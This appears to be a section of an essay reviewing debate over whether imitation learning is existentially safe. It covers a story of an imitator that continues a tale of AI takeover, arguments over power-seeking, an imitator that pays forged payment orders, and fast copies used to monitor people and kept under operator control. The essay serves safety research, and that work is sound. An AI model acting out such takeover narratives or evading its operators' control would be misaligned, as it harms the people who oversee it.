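For a Bayesian imitator, much of this follows from Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that people pursue X by every possible means assigns a very low probability to their stopping for lunch, so it soon loses its weight when they do. The cumbersome hypotheses keep their tiny weight if their special situation hasn't come up yet. The spliced programs in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about reward-maximising agents are examples. That weight matters little unless the imitator is also trained on reward.

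When Cohen gave a similar reply in 2019, Krueger called it a very good argument but was unsure whether it was decisive. Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which may learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to learn those limits, because training rewards the explanation that fits better. This answers Krueger's concern if the imitator acts only after training is finished, but not if it starts acting partway through.

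The writer Gwern Branwen put the other argument into a short story in 2022. In it, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues as such stories usually do, and the AI takes over the world. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter think it wouldn't happen by default, because "people on Earth wrote this" is both the true explanation of the text and the better one. Someone could cause it deliberately by starting such a story. But the imitator would then write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Even if an author's keyboard were connected to the internet, writing about a character who takes over the world wouldn't make it happen.

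This reply depends on the author's limited abilities, so it is less reassuring about harm that people do know how to cause. For example, a story could contain a convincing fraudulent email, word for word.

### Inability or unwillingness?

The same issue arises in Cohen and Hutter's main argument. Grilo (2024) shared a draft of their paper in a forum post also called *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and Matthew Barnett objected in the discussion that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to. We have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them extremely powerful.

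Grilo answered that most people wouldn't seek that much power, and that someone given $10 million would rather invest it safely than risk it for a chance at $10 trillion. Grilo also argued that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. Finally, Grilo said that people who want power often want praise, which requires other people to be alive. Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it.

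Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want human extinction, or the deaths of a large part of humanity, and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo thought such groups could never afford the most powerful models. He also saw a large difference between calling for extinction and being willing to cause it.

Barnett seems right that we can't tell from history whether people didn't do something because they couldn't or because they didn't want to. This hardly matters for an imitator with the same abilities as a person, since whatever has stopped people would probably stop the imitator too. But if its abilities differ from a person's, we need to know what people would choose to do with those abilities, and there is much less evidence about that.

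### When the machine can't do what the person can

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that most realistic systems can't copy people exactly in any rich domain, because a machine may be much better than people at some things and much worse at others. It is then unclear what imitation means, and a naive definition won't give us what we want.

Suppose an employee checks the signatures on payment orders, one in ten of which is forged. The employee can recognise a forgery at a glance and pays only the genuine orders, but the imitator can't tell which are genuine. It minimises its expected log loss by predicting payment with probability 0.9 for every order, so it pays 90 percent of the forgeries. Requesting a second signature for every order would be safer, but the employee never does that, so an imitator that always did would have an infinite log loss.

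Cohen replied in 2019 that sequence prediction already defines imitation as minimising KL(demonstrator||imitator). An imitator that does this will learn whatever it can. In his view, people who complain that the imitator should simply get the task done are wishing for a different, more capable kind of safe AI.

The imitator that pays the forgeries satisfies Cohen's definition as well as any imitator with the same limits could. An ideal Solomonoff imitator that saw the same signatures as the employee wouldn't have this problem, because its hypotheses would include the employee's way of recognising forgeries. Asking for help when hypotheses disagree may not solve the problem for a real imitator, because if it can't represent the difference between a forgery and a genuine signature, its hypotheses may all agree on a probability of 0.9.

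Christiano also suggested that the person and the machine could each adapt to the other, so that the machine learns any task within the abilities they share. In the example, the employee could demonstrate how to request a second signature. Cohen thought this approach would do no better than imitation. That seems too pessimistic in this case, because the machine could copy the new demonstration correctly.

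### Many imitated people at high speed

Computers can also give an imitator advantages that no person has. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether large numbers of imitated people, thinking much faster than real ones, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The training data would come from a household of people who respond at a keyboard to text, pictures and recordings. He was confident that seven billion imitations would be enough, because each could monitor one person. He thought a thousand might be enough, or even ten if they could earn enough money to pay for more.

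Cohen's first version would follow the single most probable hypothesis and stop learning once it had enough data. As Poland and Hutter showed, the limit on such a predictor's errors can be astronomically larger than the mixture's. In the discussion, Cohen described a more careful version, a forerunner of the querying imitator. It asks the household to act whenever it expects to learn more than a chosen amount, ε, from their next action. The expected information gain is

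Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν||ξ), summed over all hypotheses ν.

No term is negative, and one of them belongs to the demonstrator. So whenever the imitator acts alone,

KL(μ||ξ) ≤ ε / w(μ | h).

If ε is 0.001 nats and the demonstrator's share is 1/2, the divergence at that step is at most 0.002 nats. If the share is one in a million, the limit rises to 1,000 nats, which is so high that it guarantees practically nothing.

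One commenter noticed that this imitator might contradict itself. It doesn't learn from its own actions, so if someone asked about the weather twice, it could answer from a different hypothesis each time. Cohen proposed that it draw one hypothesis and follow it until the household next acts. As in the earlier example with "always A" and "always B", this also makes the imitator less likely to ever take a rare action.

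Another difficulty is that real people can't read everything a fast imitation has done, so someone who steps in might review only the last hundred or so actions. The commenter pointed out that a perfect imitation of this person would behave like someone with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen agreed, but expected it to remain competent at many tasks, since a single action could be a large piece of a program.

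Cohen thought the operators could control the imitations by rewarding them at almost no cost, deciding what information they received and watching everything they did. He called this "a dictator's dream". The commenter answered that no such power structure has proved very robust, and that running one might corrupt the people in charge. Less careful developers might also build capable systems first, because many tasks, possibly including dangerous ones, don't require a detailed model of people.

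Running many imitations would be a problem even if each one were perfect. Suppose an average person attempts something catastrophic once in a million years of work. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100 million years of work each calendar year, and would make about 100 such attempts in that time. Other copies might stop most of them, but copies of the same person could share blind spots. If the training data came from a large population, some of the copies would imitate the rare people Miller had in mind.

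### If the imitator keeps learning

People learn on the job for months or years, and an imitator that couldn't would be much less useful. But *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, warns that many alignment methods assume a single fixed model, so they don't suit one that keeps changing.

A proposal by Cole Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that imitation is probably safe. A critic objected that a pure imitator would be far less capable than the person it copied, because it wouldn't go on learning. Adding a separate learning method would make up the lost capability but undermine the safety argument, since imitation would then explain only part of the system's behaviour. For example, an agent that learned to play Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it kept learning in order to raise its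 score.

Wyeth replied that the system should learn only by imitating people who are themselves learning, and for long enough to copy how they learn. The theory allows this because the demonstrator μ gives probabilities after any history, so it can describe a person whose behaviour changes with everything in that history. An imitator that predicts these changes is still imitating μ, unlike one that adjusts itself to raise a score. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore covers Wyeth's version, provided that someone can build it.

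The critic doubted that anyone could, and proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The test was whether a network that had studied the full record of AlphaZero's progress up to grandmaster level, a rating of 2,500, could continue that progress to 3,500 without any change to its parameters. Wyeth agreed that it couldn't, but he thought a future imitator could if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

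Branwen described how a language model might do something similar in the board game Go. It would write out positions with an estimate of each move's value, improve the estimates by looking ahead, and then train on the improved versions. But the model would then be learning from its own search, a kind of learning that the critic said falls outside the safety argument.

The critic also imagined giving a linear algebra textbook to a language model that had never seen any linear algebra. At every new word, the model would have to make sense of the whole book again in a fixed number of steps, whereas a student's brain changes over weeks of study. Others answered that the model could write itself better explanations and build on those. The critic acknowledged that nobody had tried the experiment.

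Wyeth and the critic came closer to agreeing on a narrower proposal. If a family of learning methods includes the way a particular person learns, imitation could in principle find that method. The critic then asked why Wyeth needed anything more elaborate than a million copies of that person running at a hundred times normal speed.

Wyeth answered that the copies might not stay faithful long enough. At that speed, each would live through a thousand years in a decade. No person has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do. Asking the demonstrator for help wouldn't settle the question, because the demonstrator would be only ten years older. Cohen and Hutter's claim that very few people would accept extinction is also about people with ordinary lifespans.
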